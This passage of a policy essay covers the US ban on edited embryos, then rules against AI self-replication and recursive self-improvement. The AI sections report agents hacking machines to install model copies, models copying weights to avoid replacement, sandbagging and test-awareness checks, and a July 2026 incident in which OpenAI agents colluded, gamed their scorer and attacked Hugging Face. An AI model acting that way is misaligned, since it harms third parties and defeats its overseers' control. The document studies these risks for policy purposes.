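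In early December 2026 the rider on edited embryos was still in force, but only through a stopgap law that funds the FDA until Congress passes a regular bill. Such laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions. The House's regular 2027 bill for the FDA had reached the full committee, according to *Biotech in the FY27 Appropriations Process*, a summary by NSCEB, a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), offered by Representative Cole of Oklahoma, would extend the stopgap to March 19, 2027. The rider should survive that extension, but its future after that depends on whether the next full-year budget includes it.

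### Eight British children

The rider also blocks mitochondrial replacement. The British Parliament legalized the technique in 2015 and required a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to approve its use for each patient.

Doctors in Newcastle reported the first results from this system in July 2025. They fertilized the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. Before the egg and sperm DNA merged, they removed it from the donor's egg and replaced it with the DNA from the mother's fertilized egg. The resulting embryo had the parents' nuclear DNA and mostly the donor's mitochondria.

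Seven women gave birth to eight children, including a pair of identical twins. All the children were meeting their developmental milestones. The transfer usually carries over some of the mother's mitochondria, and the share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the newborns' blood ranged from undetectable to 16 percent. Symptoms of these diseases usually appear only at much higher levels, often around 80 percent. The children were still very young, and eight is too few to rule out uncommon harms. Still, the births gave British doctors some evidence about the risks, which American doctors cannot collect themselves.

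The FDA had asked the National Academies for advice on the question. In February 2016, about seven weeks after Congress passed the rider, their committee concluded that cautious trials could be ethical if doctors at first transferred only male embryos, since men do not normally pass on their mitochondria. A lawyer might argue that a change a boy cannot pass on is not heritable and so falls outside the rider, but the FDA has not accepted that argument.

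The FDA has shown that it will act against private clinics. John Zhang, the New York doctor who went to Mexico, had created the embryo in New York and sent it abroad, and a boy was born in 2016. In an August 2017 letter, the FDA told Zhang that he could not lawfully do this work in the United States or export such embryos, and that it could not consider his request to discuss a trial. It also objected that his company was still advertising the technique. The FDA acted more than a year after the birth, but NIH had no power to act against a private clinic.

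### The embryo-editing companies

The rider attracted little commercial opposition until 2025, when several American startups announced plans to edit embryos or were reported to have them. Unlike He Jiankui, who had worked largely in secret, these companies were looking for investors, and some wanted publicity.

The best funded is Preventive, which the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington founded in San Francisco. Particle.news' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive* reports that it has raised about $30 million. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose husband says he led the couple's investment. In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Katherine Long said that Preventive's executives had privately mentioned a couple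 with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Harrington called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until research had shown the technique to be safe.

Manhattan Genomics, founded by Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli in New York, was more open about wanting to change the law. It planned to work first in mice, then primates, then human embryos, and told NPR it hoped the evidence would persuade regulators. According to Undark, the company advocated on its website for revising both the FDA rider and the ban on federal funding for embryo research.

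The company stopped work at the end of 2025, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a hostile account. Tie blamed a conflict between the founders, and Hysolli said the dispute was over an entity Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands. In March 2026 Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reported that by September it was testing its technique on cells in New York. According to an article excerpted in the Center's *Designing babies*, Tie also argued for heritable editing in a scientific journal that month, which brought the field "under intense scrutiny" again.

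Bootstrap Bio, in California, has the broadest ambitions. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing* (2025) reported that it was raising money to eliminate inherited disease or enhance desirable traits by changing embryos' DNA. On its website, the company asks why only the smart should have access to "smart genes".

### Going abroad or around the FDA

Some of these companies have considered leaving the FDA's jurisdiction. Preventive has looked at the United Arab Emirates, where Long said embryo editing is legal, though she could not find out how the company would handle American clients. *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, describes investor information suggesting that Bootstrap Bio may have been planning to start pregnancies in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. The company's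 chief executive has talked publicly about the less drastic step of testing gene editing in adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Before these companies existed, American researchers visited Chinese laboratories in the hope of doing work they could not do at home, according to MIT Technology Review.

So far this is mostly talk, and companies raising money have reasons to overstate their progress. Still, the rider would not stop a company that did all the work abroad. The FDA's letter to Zhang suggests the agency could act if part of the work, such as making the embryos, happened in the United States.

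Origin Genomics, by contrast, said in its launch statement that it would operate only in the United States and was "solely focused on research". It hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement if a federal or state law authorizes it. Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use experimental treatments without the FDA's approval. This looks like a weak way around the rider because the federal Right to Try law covers only drugs that have completed an initial safety trial, which the rider prevents, and a state cannot waive federal drug law.

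The companies also face a private refusal from the Broad Institute, a Massachusetts research center that licenses important CRISPR patents. It told Undark that its licenses prohibit any use for human germline modification. Unlike a grant condition, a patent license restricts companies that need no public money. But patents expire, apply only in the countries that granted them, and restrict only people who need the patented technology.

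In December 2025 John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, asked the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whether Preventive was following the rules and what HHS was doing to make companies comply. He also urged HHS to work with the Department of Justice, and warned of "designer children" and eugenics (Cornyn, 2025). Cornyn treats the funding ban and the FDA rider as parts of one policy, but neither makes it illegal for Preventive to edit embryos in a laboratory with its investors' money. If the company is doing only what Harrington describes, it is probably complying with both. The letter is more important as evidence that the rider still has defenders in Congress. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School told NPR that some of the president's advisers, by contrast, want more births and are interested in reproductive technology.

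### The argument for lifting the rider

The companies say they could spare families serious disease, and that refusing even to look at the evidence is irresponsible. Harrington told NPR that people had been "burying our head in the sand" while the tools improved dramatically. Hysolli argued that if a safe technique could stop a mutation from passing to later generations, it would be more ethical to use it. Tie thinks parents should have the choice.

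They also argue that editing embryos could be simpler and cheaper than editing genes after birth. Treating a child or adult means getting the editing machinery into the right organs, which can cost millions of dollars and sometimes provokes a dangerous immune reaction. Editing a one-cell embryo might take a single injection, and Harrington has estimated that it could eventually cost a few thousand dollars.

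Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied on KQED that most of these families already have a safer option. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the same gene, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting both copies and developing the disease. A clinic can test several embryos and transfer a healthy one without editing it.

Screening cannot help when every embryo will inherit the disease, for example because both parents have two faulty copies of the gene. Such couples are rare. An analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that they account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The numbers are larger elsewhere. Perhaps 200 couples in India are at risk of this for beta thalassemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa are for sickle cell disease.

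Amato, who now advises Preventive, would start with these couples and might later include women who produce only a few embryos. Including those women would be harder to justify because clinics would have to edit embryos before they could tell which ones carried the mutation, so some healthy embryos would be edited unnecessarily. Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of another startup, said at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that using germline editing to prevent disease offered little benefit because screening already did so, and that its real use was enhancement. If he is right about the market, a rule permitting only disease prevention would leave companies with few customers and a strong reason to push for permission for other uses.

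Clinics also cannot yet confirm that they have edited an embryo correctly. CRISPR may edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others, or edit them differently, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If one cell in ten is wrong and a doctor samples five at random, the chance that all five look fine is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. A normal result would therefore be poor evidence that the whole embryo was edited correctly.

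People in the field disagree about how long solving such problems will take. Berry thought that with enough money someone could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Amato said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready. The three gene and cell therapy organizations that want a ten-year moratorium think the necessary research would take much more than a decade.

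### Has the rider held a line?

Benjamin Hurlbut, the Arizona State historian who criticized the scientists around He Jiankui, says the rider has "held a line" and given the public time to discuss whether the halt should be temporary or permanent. Hurlbut doesn't think people have used the time well, and he sees less interest among scientists in having the discussion.

The companies' behavior supports the first part of his view. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to change the rider, Origin Genomics is waiting for new legislation before it offers mitochondrial replacement, and Preventive has explored working in another country. They would not go to this trouble if they could ignore the rule. Dickey–Wicker had no comparable effect on privately funded embryo research, because researchers found private donors instead.

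Some of the credit belongs to the older requirement for FDA permission. Without any rider, the FDA stopped clinics from offering cytoplasmic transfer in 2001, and it might well have rejected every application to edit an embryo. The rider added certainty, because no company could win approval by persuading a sympathetic FDA commissioner. That certainty may be most valuable under an administration that wants less regulation.

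The bar has also made the discussion Hurlbut wants more difficult. The FDA cannot acknowledge an application, so it has no reason to hold a public hearing on one or to say what evidence would be enough. Congress could keep the bar on edited embryos and exempt mitochondrial donation, which now has British results to examine, but since 2016 it has usually renewed the same wording in budget bills that run to hundreds of pages and must pass to keep the government open.

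## Refusing autonomous self-replication in AI

In March 2024, leading AI scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere met in Beijing through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. The first, in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would bar AI systems from being able to copy or improve themselves without a human's explicit approval and help. It covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The scientists wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs. Developers would have to show, by testing or even by mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross the lines.

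In September 2025, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It asks governments for an international agreement "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Jennifer Doudna, who helped develop CRISPR, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The call does not name any red lines. Its organizers offer examples, including a ban on systems that can replicate without human authorization, but leave the choice to scientists and diplomats.

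The deadline was more ambitious than the plan for meeting it. The organizers suggested that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly might invite negotiations, or a group of willing states might announce talks on a treaty. Even if everything had gone well, governments would still have been negotiating at the deadline, with nothing yet to enforce.

### What governments have done about the deadline

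By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on an international red line against self-replication. The organizers had hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, would produce a list of clear and verifiable red lines. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named red lines as one of his four priorities there, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. But CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* identifies the official summary's recurring themes as unequal access to AI, technical capacity, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. The Dialogue's next session is in May 2027.

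Some people in Geneva also used "red lines" to mean something else. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes a discussion of prohibitions or moratoriums on AI that is incompatible with human rights and dignity. A government could support red lines of that kind without having any view on self-replication.

The G7 leaders were no more specific. At their June summit in France, they promised closer coordination on advanced AI and told officials to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

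In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, 22 presidents, prime ministers and other senior officials signed a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Within days, AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government supporting it. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before companies release their models. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", a much weaker response than refusing to do the work.

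Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. The day after the statement appeared, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A framework that took the full year would come almost a year after the campaign's deadline. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that on November 24 he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks. Governments would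 need such methods before they could jointly refuse a capability, because they cannot enforce a ban on one that each measures differently.

### An ability, an act or an experiment

A rule against self-replication could take three forms. A capability rule would ban any system that can copy itself without approval. A conduct rule would ban systems from copying themselves without approval. An experiment rule would require refusing any proposal to train a system to copy itself or to test whether it can, which is closest to what the RAC did for germline changes. The Beijing statement and the Global Call's example are both worded in terms of capability.

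The choice matters a great deal in practice:

| | Ordinary software deployment | Safety evaluation | Agent that copies itself unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rule | Prohibits any agent that could copy itself, even if it never does | Allows the test, but prohibits the system if it succeeds | Prohibits the system in advance, if someone has detected the ability |
| Conduct rule | Allows copying that a person has approved | Allows the test, because the tester asked for the copying | Prohibits the copying, but applies only once it has happened |
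| Experiment rule | Does not apply | Prohibits the test | Does not apply, because nobody proposed the copying |

None of the three rules needs to forbid ordinary deployment, in which staff or routine software start more copies of a model when demand rises. The harder case is a company that puts an AI agent in charge of its servers. An agent told to keep a busy service running may sensibly start another copy of itself, and the company may be pleased. A conduct rule therefore has to specify whether a general instruction counts as approval. One workable answer is that it does, but only on the company's own machines and up to a stated number of copies.

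A conduct rule also has to say whose approval counts. If explicit approval from any human were enough, an agent could follow a criminal's order to spread across other people's computers as a worm without breaking the rule. It would be better to require approval from the owners of the receiving computers, and laws against hacking already use a similar test.

A capability rule is problematic because a model's abilities depend on its circumstances. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay on the developer's servers, where a customer's agent cannot reach them. If the developer publishes the weights, the same model may be able to copy itself. A regulator could reasonably prohibit the model when its weights are published and allow it when they are not, but the regulator would then be regulating access to the weights as much as the model's ability.

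A rule covering experiments would catch some research that looks harmless. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied tiny models, the largest with about 1.2 million parameters, that can only reproduce. Each model writes a short program that trains its successor. The models ran in a closed sandbox without network access. In one lineage, Hintze sampled 20 offspring programs from each of three generations, and 14 or 15 of each 20 were exact copies. The rest contained fatal errors, although a version padded with harmless text passed a small error on to its descendants.

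The study addressed whether self-replicating AI could evolve, a question that matters for safety. Hintze argues that a model that copies its weights exactly cannot evolve, because selection has no variation to act on, but that a model that trains its offspring can. Reproducing by training is still technically and economically infeasible for a large, capable model. A body that refused every experiment on replication would have refused this one along with any attempt to build a dangerous replicator.

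Anthropic's safeguards were inconsistent in this study. Claude Opus 5.5, working as Hintze's coding assistant, wrote all of the self-replicating programs used in the main experiments. When Hintze asked the same model directly for such a program, Anthropic's content filter blocked the request. Five of the eight other leading models Hintze tried wrote a working one.

### Measuring the ability to self-replicate

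The main early benchmark for self-replication is RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced in 2025. It splits self-replication into four parts: obtaining computing power and money, obtaining the model's weights, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and renting a cloud provider's computers.

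The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models did better at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money, than at setting up copies and keeping them running. The institute stressed that the tasks were simplified and thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

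RepliBench scores each skill separately, so a high score doesn't show that a model can use them all in sequence. Some of its results also count at least one success in ten attempts as a pass. By that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. A model that succeeded on only 7 percent of independent attempts would pass about half the time, since 1 − 0.93^10 is about 0.52. The measure makes sense for a danger that needs to happen only once, but it is a poor guide to reliability.

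In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai showed that an AI agent with access to a computer's files could copy its own weights and start a new instance of itself. In a later version of the work, an agent running Qwen2.5-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded 70 percent of the time. The researchers gave the agent direct access to the machine that would receive the copy, so it didn't have to break in.

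Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, removed that help. Their team at Palisade Research, a non-profit, told agents to break into a second computer, install a working AI model there and check that it answered questions. They ran more than 1,000 experiments. The main results for a first target were:

| Model | Runs refused | Working copies in the remaining runs |
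|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
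| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which makes a large difference for some models. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15 percent of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 still succeeded in 73 percent.

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, which is not strictly self-replication. The Beijing statement covers new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so it might not cover a Claude agent that installs a weaker model. That looks like a mistake in the wording, since an uncontrolled copy of Qwen could do harm whichever model installed it.

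The Qwen agents did copy themselves. In one test, the researchers gave a single instruction to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The agent copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the next copy reached India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

The targets were easy, however, because each had one deliberately planted weakness and no defenses. The experiments also measured whether agents can replicate when told to, not whether they would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues cite two earlier studies on that second question. In one, more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they had control of a group of servers and came under operational pressure. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that someone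 planned to replace them.

Hintze finds some reassurance in the size of large models, which would make it easy to notice one spreading in secret. This is probably true of the largest models, but Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single data-center chip and matched GPT-5.4 in the Palisade tests.

Companies have stopped treating autonomous replication as a reason to hold a model back. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy at first listed it among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic downgraded it in 2024 and removed it from the list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. The Global Call's organizers cite these companies' policies as evidence that red lines are already coming into use, but on self-replication the policies loosened while test scores rose.

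### An ability that nobody proposed to build

A review body can refuse only what someone proposes. He Jiankui had to set out to edit an embryo, and a reviewer who learned of the plan would have known what to refuse. But a developer can produce a model capable of replicating without intending to. In the Palisade tests, an agent had to find a weakness in a website, log in to a computer, move large files, install software and start a program. Apart from the break-in, this is routine work for a systems administrator. Companies train models to program and run computers because customers will pay for it, and the ability to replicate can emerge as a by-product.

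Anthropic's models rose from 6 percent to 81 percent on the Palisade test in nine months. If a review body had announced in early 2025 that it would not consider any proposal to build self-replicating AI, Anthropic could have trained the same models without submitting a proposal. To prevent the increase, the reviewers would have had to refuse training in programming and computer use, which account for most of the models' value.

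The nearest precedent for unintended self-replication is the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's case-by-case review of somatic treatments that might accidentally alter the germline. If regulators took the same approach to AI, they would categorically refuse only the few developers who set out to build self-replicating systems, and would have to judge everyone else's models one at a time.

Developers can partly influence the outcome by guarding a model's weights and training it to refuse, as GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. Refusal training is less useful once the weights are public because, as AISI notes, people can remove the refusals cheaply. A regulator might therefore require developers to keep the weights of capable models secure, which is a clearer duty than preventing models from gaining an ability.

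The strongest objection to banning experiments is that a capability rule also requires someone to test for the ability. Without RepliBench and the Palisade tests, outsiders would know much less about how quickly models were improving. AI companies would keep releasing more capable models whether or not anyone tested them for replication, so a ban on testing would hide the danger without removing it. The six kinds of experiment that NIH prohibited in 1976 were different, because stronger versions of the organisms in question were not appearing in nature every few months.

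### Licensing the tests

Supporters of a refusal can answer that tests should be exempt. The Beijing statement calls for more adversarial testing and expects developers to prove their systems safe partly through "rigorous empirical evaluations", so its signatories can't have wanted to stop such tests. The Global Call's organizers envisage national regulators that license advanced systems and require safety audits. Such a regulator could refuse to consider any project meant to produce a self-replicating system for use, while licensing evaluators to test for the ability under containment.

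NIH did much the same in biology when it sorted permitted experiments into levels of containment. In AI, a test between two simulated machines on an isolated network might need only a notification. The Palisade chain across rented computers on three continents might need prior approval and a reliable way to shut down every copy. A license could also govern publication. AISI withheld details of its methods for high-risk tests to prevent misuse, whereas the Palisade researchers published their prompts and setup scripts. Publishing them makes the results easier to check but also helps anyone who wants to build a worm.

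The exemption would be hard to police, because testing a system's limits can involve improving it. AISI spent two weeks refining the instructions and tools it gave a leading model for hacking tests, and raised the model's score on one set of tests by nearly 10 percentage points. Evaluators need to do this, since a criminal might put in the same effort. But a developer who wanted a better replicating agent could do the same work and call it an evaluation. Licensing evaluators and keeping the improved agents out of products would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

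Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming. It found none, but admits that its monitors might miss some. In a few cases, a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently. A regulator should therefore treat a failed attempt at replication as weaker evidence than a successful one.

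### The July 2026 incident

The clearest case so far of AI agents doing serious harm on their own began as a safety test at OpenAI. On July 8, 2026, the company started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of skill at exploiting software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact on a message board that the agents had set up themselves. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

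Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at the evaluation organization METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

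Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. According to the investigators, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 percent soon took part.

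A reviewer reading OpenAI's plans on July 7 would have seen a proposal to test agents' hacking skills in isolation, which an exemption for safety tests would allow. A refusal to consider self-replication would not have applied, because OpenAI had already launched so many agents that they had no need to copy themselves. The incident shows that a large group of agents can act together against their developer's wishes without replicating.

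Case-by-case review might have done better. A reviewer could have asked whether the isolation had been tested, whether every task could be solved, and who would be watching while the agents ran. These containment questions are easier to think of after the incident, but a license for this kind of test could require answers to them from now on.

The incident also offers some support for a rule against replication. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. It fell partly because the runs ended and partly because the agents had found little that helped them fool the scorer. But agents that had copied themselves to outside computers could have kept going after OpenAI's runs ended, and someone would have had to find and stop every copy.

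In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since proposed that independent researchers investigate the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. If they could trace the behavior to a recognizable kind of training, a review body would at last have a definite class of proposals to refuse. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a developer might train its next model the same way before the results arrived.

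## Refusing recursive self-improvement in AI

A model can become able to copy itself as a by-product of learning to program, but companies train more capable successors deliberately. A large training run takes months and a vast amount of electricity, and someone has to decide to pay for it, so a review body would have a proposal to refuse. However, it would struggle to decide which proposals count as recursive self-improvement, because companies already use AI in nearly every stage of building AI.

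### How the loop works

Developers improve a model by repeating five steps. They choose a question, such as whether different training data would make the model better at mathematics. They write code to test it, run the experiment, often on a small model, and judge whether the improvement is real. Once they have enough improvements, the company's leaders approve a full training run. The new model then helps with the same steps for its successor, and if it is better at them than the old model was, the successor may arrive sooner.

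Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, describes how Claude and the company's staff divide this work:

| Step | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Suggests next steps and sometimes proposes experiments | Decide which problems are worth working on |
| Writing code | Writes most of it | Set the goal and review the changes |
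| Running experiments | Runs, times, fixes and repeats them | Define success and provide the computing power |
| Judging results | Scores them against a measure that people have set | Decide which results to trust and when to give up on an approach |
| Approving training runs | None that the company describes | Decide when to start and what to spend |

Recursive self-improvement accelerates only if each generation of AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems grow harder. Suppose one generation of models takes six months to develop, and each new generation makes research 50 percent faster but leaves problems that need 20 percent more work. The next generation would take 6 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 months, or 4.8, and the one after that about 3.8. If the remaining problems needed 80 percent more work instead, the next generation would take 7.2 months and progress would slow. Much of the argument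 about an "intelligence explosion" is over which of these two percentages will be larger.

### How much of the work AI does

The 80 percent figure for Anthropic's code, cited earlier, is the share of lines merged into the company's production code that it can trace to Claude. Before February 2025, that share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Both figures cover only code, so neither measures Claude's share of AI research.

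In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March survey of 130 people on the company's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

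METR's own estimate, that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising about twice as fast as before, is lower still. The three figures cover different periods and measure different things, but they get smaller as they get closer to measuring how fast models are improving, which is what a regulator would care about. One would expect this pattern if writing code was only part of the work of improving models.

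Claude does best when someone else has defined success. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The test measures the speed of the training code, not of Claude itself, and Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up in real training. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, mistakenly takes the figure to mean that Claude itself runs 52 times faster.

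In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

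Anthropic also tested models' research judgment. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude may be good at correcting a researcher's mistakes without yet being good at leading the research.

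In its October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google concluded that AI had automated some parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

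Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a skeptical essay on a Chinese technology site, reports that as of September, AI had written most of the code in 91.3 percent of Google's code changes. Google called a change fully autonomous if a person had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions, and only 11.9 percent qualified. In the other 88.1 percent, people set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote important parts. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since a change counts as autonomous even if a person stepped in twice, but as human-guided if a person sent three trivial messages.

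A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report by calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) describes this as AI helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, and notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

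Both statements may be true. Google's report examined whether research as a whole had sped up, using figures that ran to September, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining four releases between mid-October and mid-November. He also used "recursive self-improvement" to describe work that people direct. If a ban had used the term without defining it, his interview would have sounded like an admission of violating the ban.

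The best evidence on whether AI can do without people's ideas comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the published method, and they ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. The best result, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models came closer to matching the human method, but they already knew about it.

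The models were compared with only one human method, which was hard to match because researchers publish the ideas that worked, not their typical attempts. Even so, the test is closer to full recursive self-improvement than Anthropic's figures for code are, and it suggests that people were still contributing something important as of October.

### Three definitions and four pieces of work

A review body that refused to consider proposals for recursive self-improvement could define the class in at least three ways. An assistance rule would prohibit using AI in any work meant to improve AI. An approval rule would prohibit AI systems from improving AI without a person's approval. This is close to the red line that scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024. An autonomy rule would prohibit projects in which an AI system does the whole job, from choosing the questions to training a successor at least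 as capable as itself, without people making the main decisions.

Here are four examples of AI development work. In the first, an engineer asks Claude to fix a slow step in the training software, reads the new code and merges it. In the second, a program trains 200 small models with different settings, such as how strongly a model adjusts after each mistake, and keeps the best combination. In the third, a company trains a small, cheap model to imitate a large one's answers. In the fourth, a company gives a group of AI agents a budget and leaves them to design and train their own replacement.

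| | Assistance rule | Approval rule | Autonomy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer merges AI-written code | Prohibited | Allowed, because merging is approval | Allowed |
| Program searches for training settings | Prohibited if the program uses AI | Allowed, if approving the whole search is enough | Allowed, because people decide what to search and whether to use the result |
| Small model learns from a larger one | Prohibited | Allowed, because people order the training | Allowed, because the small model is usually the weaker one |
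| Agents train their successor unattended | Prohibited | Allowed, if a manager signed off beforehand | Prohibited |

The assistance rule is far too broad. It would have stopped most code changes at Google and most new code at Anthropic. It would also stop companies from making small models that are cheaper to run but no more capable than existing ones. The rule would be awkward to word, too. A simple program can search over training settings by trying combinations at random, and the rule would apply to that search only if the company used something more sophisticated. Reviewers would soon have to decide case by case which ordinary work to exempt.

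The approval rule has the opposite fault, because a company can satisfy it with one signature. A manager who authorizes the unattended run on its first day has approved it, even if nobody checks on it again until the successor is finished. The Beijing scientists asked for a person's help as well as approval, but a company could supply token help just as easily.

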